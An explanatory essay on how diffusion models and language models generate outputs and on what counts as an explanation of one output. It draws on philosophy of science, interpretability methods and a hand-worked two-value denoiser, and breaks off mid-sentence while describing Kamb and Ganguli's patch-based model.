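# What counts as an explanation of a generative model's output: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

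## How does a generative model make an output, and what can be asked about it?

A generative model is a trained system that produces new text, images or other data, usually from a prompt (the user's written request) and some random numbers. Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released image generators that many researchers study, turns a prompt such as "a horse by a lake" into a picture. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text. People who use or study these systems often want to know why an output came out as it did. For example, they may ask why the lake has a boat that nobody requested, or why the horse closely resembles one in a known photograph. Researchers now have several methods for answering such questions, some based on the network's interior and others on the prompt or the training data, but it is far from obvious which of the answers count as explanations. Judging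 them requires some idea of how the output is made. Image generators mostly use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes noise in repeated steps until an image remains.

### Training the denoiser

A diffusion model is built around a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program takes a clean image, adds random noise to every pixel, gives the network the noisy version and the amount of noise, and compares the network's output with the clean original. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with other images and noise levels. The result is a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one.

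Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as the average, over images and noise, of

‖D(y + n, s) − y‖²

Here y is a training image, n is the added noise, s is the noise level (the standard deviation of the noise, roughly its typical size at each pixel), and D is the denoiser. The double bars denote the distance between two images. One network handles every noise level, with s as an extra input. A separate network for each step would multiply training time and storage by the number of steps (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). Many systems train the network to predict the noise instead of the clean image. The two approaches are nearly equivalent, because subtracting the estimated noise from the noisy image gives an estimate of the clean one.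 *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) gives the conversion.

A denoiser cannot recover information that noise has destroyed. Under heavy noise, many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of those images, weighted by how likely each one is, so it looks blurry. Karras and colleagues computed this ideal estimate exactly for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny photographs, and found that it approaches the mean of the whole dataset as the noise increases.

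### From noise to picture

After training the weights stay fixed. To make a picture, a program called the sampler starts from an image of pure noise and repeats one step. The denoiser estimates the clean image behind the current noisy one, and the sampler moves the current image part of the way towards that estimate, which leaves an image with somewhat less noise in it. The denoiser then makes a fresh estimate from there. In symbols:

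x′ = D + (s′/s)(x − D)

The current image x is stored as a long list of numbers, and its noise level is s. The next image is x′, with a lower noise level s′. The denoiser's estimate at this point is D(x, s), written D for short. The step keeps a fraction s′/s of the gap between the current image and the estimate, so if the noise level halves, half of the gap remains. At the last step s′ is zero, so the output is the denoiser's final estimate.

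Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling of Diffusion-based Generative Models*, derive the same rule, written as a weighted average of the current image and the estimate. The rule holds for Euler's method, the simplest way of taking the steps. More elaborate methods correct the estimate a little before using it. Up to scaling, the rule is also the DDIM sampler, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* counts among the most popular in use.

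The formula allows s′ to be set to zero at once, finishing in a single step, but the first estimate, made from pure noise, is close to the average of everything in the training set. Small steps help because each one removes some noise, which leaves fewer clean images compatible with the result, so the next estimate can be sharper. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the process as a gradual refinement of coarse structure into fine detail. Chen and colleagues traced thousands of sampling paths and found that they all had almost the same "boomerang" shape, whatever the picture or prompt. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the paths strayed about 30 units from the straight line between start and finish, which was about 8,800 units long.

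A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into a list of numbers. The denoiser takes this list as an extra input at every step, so D estimates the clean image from both the noisy image and the prompt. Stable Diffusion and many other systems run the whole loop, with the same formula, on a compressed version of the image and convert the result into pixels at the end.

The remaining input is the random noise that the process starts from. Computers calculate random numbers from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same noise. Some samplers also add fresh noise at each step, and the seed determines that too. Others add none, and then, as Karras and colleagues note, the initial noise image is the only source of randomness. In either case, the sampling procedure, weights, prompt, settings and seed are together enough in principle to recompute the picture, though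 whether they also explain it is a separate question. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the company's widely used software for running diffusion models, warns that in practice even an identical seed does not guarantee an identical result. One reason is that graphics processors and ordinary processors generate random numbers differently. Another is that some operations on graphics processors can vary from run to run.

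In the models that researchers have examined, the seed affects the picture in consistent ways. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) used 1,024 seeds and some 22,500 prompts to generate about 46 million images with two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, then trained a classifier to identify the seed from the picture alone. On Stable Diffusion 2.0 the classifier was right 99.99% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Certain seeds tended to give greyscale pictures or pictures with a border, whatever the prompt. With the same seed, a horse stayed in roughly the same position in the frame when the adjectives before "horse" changed. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested eight seeds on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with prompts for four objects of one kind, and found that the objects tended to appear in different regions depending on the seed. These are old models, and newer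 ones may depend on the seed less.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* also reports an experiment that switched seeds partway through a run. The initial noise governed the content, and the later switch had no visible effect. This result shows little about the effect of later noise, because the experiment used DDIM, which in its usual form adds no fresh noise after the start. In that form, switching the seed midway cannot change the output.

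### A model small enough to work by hand

Suppose the training data consist of two "images", each a single number: −1 and +1. (Karras and colleagues use the same pair to sketch how sampling paths bend.) For any finite training set the ideal denoiser has an exact formula, which Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, set out. It is a weighted average of the training items. The weight on an item at distance d from the current point is proportional to exp(−d²/2s²), so near items count for more than far ones, and the difference grows as the noise level falls. With only −1 and +1 to average, the weight on +1 works out at 1/(1 + exp(−2x/s²)), the weight on −1 is the remainder, and the average is

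D(x, s) = tanh(x/s²)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through the origin. When s is large, the estimate is near zero, halfway between the two training values, which is this model's equivalent of the blur. When s is small, the estimate is close to +1 for nearly any positive x and −1 for nearly any negative x.

Suppose the sampler starts at x = 1.5 and uses noise levels 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. At the first step, D is tanh(1.5/4), or 0.358, so the gap between x and D is 1.142. Because the noise level halves, half of the gap remains, and the next value is 0.358 + 0.571 = 0.929. The other two steps follow the same rule.

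| Noise level s | Current value x | Estimate D | Next noise level s′ | Next value x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.358 | 1 | 0.929 |
| 1 | 0.929 | 0.730 | 0.5 | 0.830 |
| 0.5 | 0.830 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.997 |

So the values are 1.5, 0.93, 0.83 and 0.997, and the output is very close to the training value +1. A single jump from the start to zero noise would have returned 0.358, which isn't close to either training value. Starting at −1.5 gives the same values with their signs reversed, ending at −0.997.

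The example simplifies in two ways. First, it uses very few steps. From a start of 0.1, its three steps end at 0.24, though a sampler with many small steps would also take that start to +1. (Karras and colleagues used 35 evaluations of the network for each CIFAR-10 image.) Second, its first noise level is too low. In a real system, that level is so much larger than the spread of the data that the starting image bears practically no trace of any training image. Karras and colleagues begin at 80 for data with a spread of 0.5. The example also uses an ideal denoiser, which can generate only its training data, while the trained networks in actual use mostly produce new images. Adding more steps would not remove this difference.

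### Language models

A language model generates its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives high probability to the token that came next in real documents. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it, as described in Chen's guide to generative models. Generating text this way uses randomness at every token, whereas a diffusion sampler that adds no noise along the way uses it only at the start. Appended tokens also stay fixed, while each diffusion step can change the entire image.

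### Questions about one output

People want to know different things about an output. In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine workshops with 43 software engineers, showed them code that real models had written, and asked what they would want to know. The questions fell into 11 categories. Some asked why, or why not, some asked what would happen if the input changed, and others concerned the training data or how the system works in general. People looking at pictures may well care about other things, but the same kinds of question come up, for example about the picture of the horse by the lake, which includes a boat nobody asked for.

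- Why does the picture contain a boat? An answer has to name something that the boat depends on, and there are several places to look: the word "lake", the starting noise, some part of the network, the photographs of lakes in the training set.
- Why a boat and not a swan? This is a contrastive question, one of the form "why this rather than that?". It asks only for what separates the two outcomes. Whatever would have been the same with a swan on the water drops out of the answer.
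- Which words of the prompt mattered? *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) takes explaining a generative model to mean more or less this, finding out how particular parts of the input influence the output. The answer is a score for each word.
- Which training images mattered? *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (2025) connects the question with authorship and copyright, where somebody may have a claim to press. Here the answer is a ranking of images from the training set.
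- Why is the picture new, and not a copy of a training image? Scores for words or images will not settle this one, since it concerns what the network learned from its training data as a whole.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that three families of method share one mathematical form. Each takes an output and assigns scores to parts of the input, items of training data, or components of the network. This common form is useful for designing methods, but it can mislead readers into treating the scores as shares of one total. A high score for the word "lake" in the prompt and a high score for a training photograph of a lake may both be right, because they are answers to different questions.

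The two-value model makes this easy to see, because each answer can be worked out by arithmetic. Here are correct answers to three different questions about the run from 1.5, none of which would answer either of the other questions. The run ended near +1 rather than −1 because it started above zero. It did not end near 3 because the training data contain no 3. The training value +1 mattered more than −1, with weights of 0.68 and 0.32 at the first step and 0.999 and 0.001 by the last.

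The first of them depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if some stated factor had been different. If the run had started at −1.5 instead, it would have ended near −1, so the sign of the starting value made a difference. The size of the starting value made hardly any difference, because a run that starts at 2.5 ends at 0.9999.

Researchers ask the same kind of question about the inside of a network using ablation, also called knockout. They switch off one part by setting its value to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, then run the model again to see what changes. If the boat disappears, it depended on that part, at least in that run and with that way of switching the part off.

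The part in question may be a feature, meaning a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as fur or water. One common way to find features is to train a second model on the activity of the first, for instance the sparse autoencoder that *Deciphering Personalization* (2025) mentions for image generators, which re-expresses the activity of many neurons through a few active units at a time. To put a name to a feature, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) explains, the existing method for vision models is to collect the images that activate it most strongly and have another model describe them. (The word also keeps its everyday sense, in which the boat is a feature of the picture.)

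A circuit is a larger unit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that someone proposes is responsible for a given behaviour, such as drawing boats on lakes. Researchers commonly test this proposal by ablation, which means switching off parts inside or outside the circuit and checking whether the model still draws the boats.

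## Does a full description of the procedure explain the output?

Someone who asks why there is a boat on the lake might get three quite different replies that are easy to confuse.

The sampling procedure by itself explains some things that all of a model's pictures share, such as why the rough layout appears before the fine detail. It can't explain why one picture has a boat and another doesn't, because the model follows the same procedure for both.

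The full description consists of the procedure, weights, prompt, settings and seed. In principle, these are enough to recompute a particular picture, including details such as a boat.

A selection includes only the factors that some feature of the picture depends on. For example, "The model put a boat there because the prompt mentions a lake" is a selection. It may be false, and it leaves out nearly everything that happened.

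Most people would agree that the recipe alone does not explain the boat, but it is harder to say whether the full description does, or whether only a selection from it could. Philosophers of science argued over a version of this question long before image generators existed. Most of them assumed that an account can be accurate without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which describes how a species looks but not why it looks that way. Philosophers disagreed about what a description needs in order to explain something.

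### The case for yes

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the classic account of explanation in 1948. Philosophers call it the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, to do with laws). On this account, to explain an event is to deduce from true statements that it happened. At least one of those statements must be a law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, an astronomer can deduce where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the Sun, and their present positions and velocities.

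Recomputing a picture has the same form as calculating Mars's future position from Newton's laws. The sampler's rule and the trained network take the place of the laws, the prompt, settings and seed take the place of the present positions, and the picture can be deduced from them. If anything, the picture fits this form better, because the full description omits almost nothing that affects the pixels, while an astronomer who uses only the Sun and Mars ignores the pull of the other planets.

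Hempel thought that a derivation gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances. Michael Scriven pointed out that a man can explain why an inkwell fell over by saying that his knee hit the desk, without mentioning any law. Hempel replied that the man tacitly relies on a regularity connecting knocked desks with toppled inkwells. Without that regularity, he has said only that one thing happened and then another. By the same reasoning, "because the prompt mentions a lake" explains the boat only if something about the network makes it true, and one would look for that in the full description.

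The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out three further arguments for detail, which Elliott Sober made in 1999. First, he argued that lower-level detail never makes an explanation worse, and that the strongest objection to it is that it "explains too much". Second, he argued that lower-level processes are what actually produce higher-level ones. Third, he argued that physics is causally complete in a way that no other science is. An image generator is complete in a similar sense, since its arithmetic determines every pixel.

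This is a decent case, and parts of it survive everything below. There are two awkward spots in it, though, even before the counterexamples.

One objection to counting the full description as an explanation is that Hempel required explanations to include a law, and a trained network is not a law of nature. He strictly distinguished laws from accidental generalisations. That all gases expand when heated under constant pressure is a law. That all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald is, if true, an accident, and it doesn't explain why any of them is bald. The network seems closer to the gas law, because feeding it different noise would produce whatever picture the arithmetic gives, whereas joining the board would not make anyone bald. Philosophers still disagree about whether generalisations with exceptions, such as Mendel's rule of inheritance, count as laws, so it would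 be harsh to reject the full description on this ground.

A full description of the procedure lets us derive a grid of pixel values, but concluding that "the picture contains a boat" requires a further premise about which grids show boats. The description doesn't supply this premise. In practice, somebody looks at the picture. Adding an object detector to the derivation would close the logical gap, but the detector is another trained network whose outputs also need explaining.

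### Derivations that don't explain

The best-known counterexample, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, involves a flagpole. One can derive the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the Sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this does seem to explain the shadow. But one can also derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow. That derivation meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions equally well, yet it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

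Denoisers have the same problem. In the two-value model, where the training data are just −1 and +1, a run that starts at 1.5 ends at 0.9974. Each step turns a larger input into a larger output, so no two starting values lead to the same end, and the steps can be reversed. Working backwards from 0.9974 with the same noise levels gives 1.50. The output and the rule together therefore entail the starting noise. But the output does not explain the noise, which a random number generator produced before the denoiser ran.

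A defender can answer the flagpole example by requiring derivations to run from causes to effects, as the full description already does. But adding this requirement means accepting that explaining an event takes more than deriving it, so being able to derive the picture is not enough to show that anyone has explained it.

Wesley Salmon's counterexample is harder to answer because its derivation runs in the right direction. It illustrates his point that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. John Jones is a male who regularly takes them. Therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not the reason he fails to get pregnant.

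A full description of the procedure contains many irrelevant details, like the birth control pills taken by a man who doesn't become pregnant. Every run of the two-value model that starts at exactly 1.5, with those noise levels, ends above zero. One can derive a positive output from this, but any other positive start would have given one too. Salmon proposed a test for relevance: within a given group, a factor is relevant only if it changes the probability of the outcome. Among men, the pills leave the probability of pregnancy at zero. Among runs that start above zero, the probability of ending above zero is 1, and learning that the start was exactly 1.5 doesn't change it. Irrelevant details are harder to spot in a real image generator. If the prompt asked for "a beautiful lake", nobody can tell by reading the full description whether "beautiful" had anything to do with the boat in the image.

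Salmon also concluded from his test that in a truly random process, the same facts explain an outcome when it occurs and its absence when it doesn't, because nothing further separates the two cases. This conclusion fits image generators badly, because the seed does separate them. Suppose that one picture in ten from a certain prompt has a boat. Someone who explains the boat in a particular picture by citing only the prompt and this rate has left out the seed.

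In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam argued that too much detail can make an explanation worse. His example is a rigid board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch wide. A square peg slightly narrower than an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the peg and the board are rigid and the peg is too wide at the corners. In principle, one could instead derive that the peg never gets through the round hole from the path of every atom in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this derivation was at best a terrible explanation. It buries the relevant facts, size and shape, among a vast number of irrelevant ones, and it covers only this peg, whereas the geometry covers any rigid peg of that size.

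The two-value model has an equivalent of the geometry, which shows why the sign of the starting value decides whether the output is +1 or −1. The denoiser's estimate always has the same sign as the current value. Each step moves the value partway to the estimate, and the last step moves it all the way. Each step therefore preserves the sign, so a run that starts above zero ends above zero. This short argument holds for every starting value and any decreasing series of noise levels.

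The record of the run is 1.5, 0.93, 0.83, 0.997, and nothing in it shows that the sign is what mattered. The dip to 0.83 didn't matter, because a run from 2.5 goes 2.5, 1.53, 1.22, 0.9999, with no such dip, and ends at almost the same value. But someone who had only the first record could just as easily guess that the dip was what mattered.

Putnam's example has limited bearing on real denoisers. The size of a peg is easy to see, and the sign of a number is even easier, but nobody has shown that a comparably simple property of the noise determines whether a boat appears on a lake. If such a property exists, a step-by-step derivation obscures it, so we need other evidence to establish whether it does.

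### Why this rather than that

Bas van Fraassen traced the difficulty to the question being asked. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate an apple rather than a pear, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first question but not the others. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* summarizes van Fraassen's view that what we explain is a fact together with a set of alternatives that did not come true, called foils. On this view, to explain the fact is, very roughly, to show what picked it out from among them. Even a plain "why?" usually has an implied foil, if only that the thing might not have happened.

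What explains the boat depends on the foil. The word "lake" might explain why there is a boat rather than open water, but not why the boat is on the left rather than the right, for which the seed is a better candidate. The explanation also depends on the foil in the two-value model. The sign doesn't explain why the run from 1.5 ended at 0.997 rather than 0.358, where a single jump would have taken it, because both numbers are positive. The run ended at 0.997 because the sampler took three steps, so the steps do sometimes belong in the explanation.

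The full description is the same whichever of these questions someone asks, which is a reason to doubt that, as it stands, it answers any of them.

People also ask "why?" when they want a justification. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that someone who asks a language model "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make the answer make sense, not the chain of activations that produced it. This seems right about ordinary conversation. But an answer need not have depended on the reasons that would support it, and the philosophers discussed here wanted to know why something happened.

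### Factors that make a difference

On James Woodward's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an explanation shows what the outcome depends on. It needs a true generalisation that connects some factors with the outcome, and the actual values of those factors, from which the outcome follows. The generalisation must also tell us how the outcome would have changed if somebody had intervened to change the factors. For example, an explanation of the electric field around a long charged wire also covers what the field would have been with more charge, at a greater distance, or with the wire bent into a loop. It leaves out the wire's colour, because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field. For the same reason, birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't get pregnant.

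Researchers now apply the same test to language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model does when someone edits the prompt. If misleading parameter names caused a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

By Woodward's standard, which judges an explanation by the what-if questions it answers, a full description of the procedure ought to be a very deep explanation of the output. The description is a program, so anyone can change the seed or delete a word from the prompt and see what comes out. In that sense, it covers every what-if question about the inputs. A record of one run fails the standard because it gives only the actual outcome. Franklin-Hall and Weslake have raised a general version of this problem as an objection to Woodward's account. They argue that if the best explanation is the one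 that covers the most what-if questions, then the most detailed explanation is always the best.

One answer is that the program gives these results one at a time, and only after it has been run. Somebody who has tried forty other seeds knows forty-one outcomes, but may still have no idea what they depend on. A new seed also replaces the whole noise image at once. If the boat then disappears, we learn that it depended on the noise, but not which feature of the noise mattered. This answer seems fair, but it adds a requirement that the generalisation be in terms that somebody can understand and vary separately. Woodward's conditions, as stated above, don't clearly include that.

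Michael Strevens's account of explanation includes a procedure for selecting the relevant causes. He starts with premises that fully describe an event's causes and entail that the event occurs. He then removes every premise the entailment doesn't need and weakens each of the others as far as he can while preserving the entailment. The remaining premises describe the difference-makers, the causal factors that matter to whether the event occurs. When a stone breaks a window, the stone's exact path affects how the glass breaks but not whether it breaks, so an explanation of only why the window broke omits the exact path.

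In the two-value model, the premises are that the run starts at 1.5, that the noise levels are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and that the estimate is tanh(x/s²). The event is that the output is above zero. The procedure weakens "starts at 1.5" to "starts above zero", the particular noise levels to any falling series that ends at zero, and the formula to "the estimate has the same sign as the current value". These weaker premises give the sign argument from earlier, now reached by a procedure instead of by insight.

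The more precisely we specify the output to be explained, the more of the full description the explanation needs. Suppose we ask why the output lies within 0.01 of +1. With these noise levels, the run has to start above about 1.15 to end there, so the explanation must include the noise levels and a stronger condition than "above zero". If we ask why the output was 0.9974 and not 0.9975, even the second decimal of the start matters, because a run from 1.51 ends at 0.9975. For a picture, the extreme case would be to ask why every pixel has its exact value, and almost everything in the full description makes a difference to that. The full description therefore explains the exact output, but people hardly ever want to know that.

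Strevens also requires the cases that a premise covers to be neighbours in terms of the underlying physics. This excludes premises such as "there was either a stone or a sonic boom", which is weaker than "there was a stone" but still entails that a window broke. The rule seems very sensible for image generators. Without it, one could replace "the seed was 17" with "the seed was one of those that give a boat", which entails the boat and explains nothing. The rule is easy to apply in the two-value model, where the positive starts form one unbroken range. It is much less clear which real noise images should count as neighbours, and critics of Strevens similarly object that physics may offer no principled basis for such judgements.

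### The Donkey Kong transistor

So far difference-makers look like the right thing to select. An experiment on an old computer chip shows how they can go wrong.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how a system works if researchers had unlimited data about it. They chose the processor of an early Atari games console because engineers designed it and understand it at every level. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors and their connections. A simulation based on this map was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it recorded the state of every transistor and wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording therefore had a full description of the chip's procedure, in the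 sense used in this section.

Jonas and Kording's analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. They then tried ablation, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest stopped only one or two games, so a researcher might mistakenly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

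The chip has no transistor specific to Donkey Kong. Its transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, which one game happened to need in order to start and another did not. Jonas and Kording call the finding of a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading", although the game does fail to start without that transistor. The finding probably can't be used to predict which other games would fail. An account of how the chip works would be that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by having the arithmetic unit add two stored numbers) and stores the result. That account mostly ignores individual transistors, and it holds for every game.

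Jonas and Kording tested ablation on whole games, and they suggest that it could have given more meaningful results if the chip had repeated a single operation, so their result doesn't discredit ablation in general. They also never doubted that people can understand the chip. Engineers understand it because they know its design. A trained network has no such design to consult, which makes it harder to understand.

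### How much detail is enough?

Philosophers who think that explaining something means describing its mechanism have disagreed about how much detail an explanation needs, and so about whether an explanation of the chip should still have gone down to the transistors. Carl Craver criticised Hodgkin and Huxley's famous model of how nerve cells fire as a "mechanism sketch", because it assigned a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but didn't specify the molecular machinery that moves them. Critics took mechanists like him to hold that more detail is always better, and objected that leaving detail out sometimes improves an explanation. Craver denies holding that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists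 omit details for good practical reasons.

In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan tried to say where a mechanistic explanation may stop. Only relevant detail counts towards completeness, but "relevant" can't cover everything that would make some difference, or every explanation would have to go down to quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas. Most mechanists prefer an account in terms of moving molecules to one in terms of pressure and temperature. They don't demand the exact forces between the molecules, though these make some difference too. Craver and Kaplan look for a rule that permits the molecular account without requiring those forces.

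Even the full description of a picture relies on a rule of this kind, because it leaves out whatever seems to make no difference. It includes the arithmetic but omits the graphics card's transistors and voltages and the temperature of the room, since a different card would usually give nearly the same picture. When it doesn't, the hardware becomes relevant and people do mention it. The only disagreement is then whether to keep leaving things out until what remains is relevant to the boat.

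Sober would reply that the extra detail at least does no harm. The encyclopedia's counterexample is lung cancer. Each carcinogen in smoke is a lower-level cause that accounts for only some of the cases, while "smoking" makes a difference to most. Someone who replaced "smoking" with one carcinogen would have more detail but understand the disease less well. Similarly, the exact numbers inside the network account for one picture of a lake, but if the word "lake" tends to produce boats, that tendency accounts for a great many pictures.

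### What if nothing short is true?

All of this assumes that there is something to select, which Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give a reason to doubt in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects, together with its training, in under 100 lines of code that students learn to understand. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Anyone can inspect all the weights and every intermediate value, and they accept that this is a complete description. Yet they know of nobody who could explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

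Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network probably can't be compressed into a description that is short enough to understand and still works. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. For Go, people have tried for centuries to reduce good play to instructions, largely without success, and however many rules they collect, the ones they have left out still matter. Recognising objects is more like Go. It depends on many particular facts that don't follow from any principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and a network that performs well has to store such facts somewhere. Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison with a gas, whose atoms can be summarised by a temperature and a pressure, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, unlike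 the parts of a brain. They recommended studying how networks learn instead.

The argument is persuasive about short working models of everything a network does, but a question about one boat is much smaller. We can say that the stone broke the window without a compact theory of glass, and a selection for one picture doesn't have to reproduce all the others. Lillicrap and Kording do establish that knowing the training program thoroughly is no substitute for knowing what the training produced, since the two differ so much in length. They also wrote that an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks might yet be found.

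Whether a full description of the procedure explains the output is still in dispute. In 2015, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* asked what it would mean to understand an artificial network whose connections, learning rule and entire training history we know. In 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* described researchers who can measure and manipulate everything inside a language model and have many intriguing results, but agree little on an overall framework.

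### Is the explanation in there already?

A defender of the full description could also reply that the sign argument followed from the two-value model's formula and rule, with no added facts. On this view, if a selection only repeats part of the full description, then the full description contains every selection, and anyone who has it already has every explanation.

David Lewis's view gives this reply some support. For Lewis, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is enormous, as the online guide *Causal Explanation* points out, so anyone giving an explanation has to choose a part of it. On Lewis's view, the whole history would also explain the event, but choosing a part is more helpful because the whole would be tediously long. Strevens and van Fraassen disagree, because for them the choosing is what turns a history into an explanation. It's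 hard to see what experiment could settle this, and the disagreement may be partly about what the word "explanation" means.

In practice, someone with a full description of a procedure may still have to work out the explanation, just as mathematicians have to prove theorems that already follow from the axioms of arithmetic. For the two-value model, this work took a few lines. Someone had to choose a foil (−1, rather than 3 or 0.358), notice that the estimate has the same sign as the current value, and see that no step could undo this. All of it was implicit in the formula, but a person could run the formula many times without noticing.

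Nobody can work out how a real image generator behaves by inspecting a formula. For example, *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* reports that some seeds lead Stable Diffusion 2.0 to produce greyscale images. This effect was implicit in the model's weights once training ended, and anyone could download them, but the researchers found it only by generating many images and comparing them. The comparison showed which seeds have the effect, but not what property of their noise causes it.

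## Why do diffusion models make new images instead of copies?

A diffusion model with an ideal denoiser can generate only its training data, but real models copy only occasionally. So the procedure doesn't explain why real models make new images, and would even lead us to expect copies. Running a particular model will show that its images are new, but not why.

### The ideal denoiser copies

Suppose that a training set has N images, y₁ to y_N, and that the denoiser receives a noisy image x at noise level s. One of the training images, plus noise, became x, and nothing in the input identifies which. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate. Before anyone looks at x, all N are equally likely. The chance that noise turns yᵢ into x is proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2s²), because the noise at each pixel follows a bell curve of width s. Dividing by the total over the whole training set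 gives the probability that yᵢ is the source:

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2s²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2s²)

For this x, the expected error of an estimate D is Σ wᵢ‖D − yᵢ‖². Its derivative with respect to D is 2Σ wᵢ(D − yᵢ). The weights add up to 1, so the derivative is zero only at

D(x, s) = Σ wᵢyᵢ

The denoiser with the lowest possible training error therefore outputs a weighted average of the training images, just as the tanh formula in the two-value model gives a weighted average of −1 and +1.

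As the noise level falls, the nearest training image soon gets nearly all the weight. Suppose the squared distances from x to the two nearest training images are 100 and 110. At noise level 10, the nearer image has 1.05 times the weight of the other. At level 1 it has 148 times the weight, and at level 0.5 about 485 million times.

With enough steps, a sampler that uses this denoiser ends at a training image. Each step moves the current image towards the weighted average. A training image that is slightly closer than the rest has slightly more weight, so the step brings the current image closer to it and raises its weight again. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback, which soon gives one training image nearly all the weight. They also point out that the ideal denoiser exactly reverses the process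 of adding noise. That process started from the training set, so the reversed process ends there, with each training image equally likely.

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a denoiser that captured the true distribution of photographs, including those outside the training set, would have a higher training error than one that copies its training images. For data in well-separated clusters, the difference stays large at low noise levels unless the number of training images is exponential in the number of pixels.

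A diffusion model must therefore produce new images because its network doesn't reach the lowest possible training error. But a network could miss that minimum in many ways, and most of them would presumably produce useless images.

### Different networks fail alike

In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) gave the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10 and four trained networks the same noisy images, 10,000 at each of 150 noise levels, and compared their estimates. The networks came close to the ideal at low and high noise but departed from it at levels between about 0.3 and 10. In that range their estimates had similar errors, although two of the four were transformers, whose design is very different from the others'. The paper also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that separately trained models turn the same starting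 noise into nearly identical pictures. Chance differences in training would be unlikely to produce such similar results, so the networks probably share some bias.

### Building an image from patches

Kamb and Ganguli look for that bias in the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This design makes the networks local, meaning that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. It also makes them equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so a patch gets the same treatment wherever it appears. The ideal denoiser has neither property. Its weights depend on distances between whole images, so changing the top left corner of x can change the estimate at the bottom right.

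Kamb and Ganguli then derived the best denoiser available to a network under each constraint. With equivariance alone it still copies, except that the copy may be shifted up, down or sideways. With locality alone, different parts of the picture can come from different training images, but each part keeps the position it had in its source. When both constraints apply, a patch can come from anywhere in any training image. Kamb and Ganguli call this version the equivariant local score machine, or ELS machine. It needs no training. For a pixel p, its estimate is

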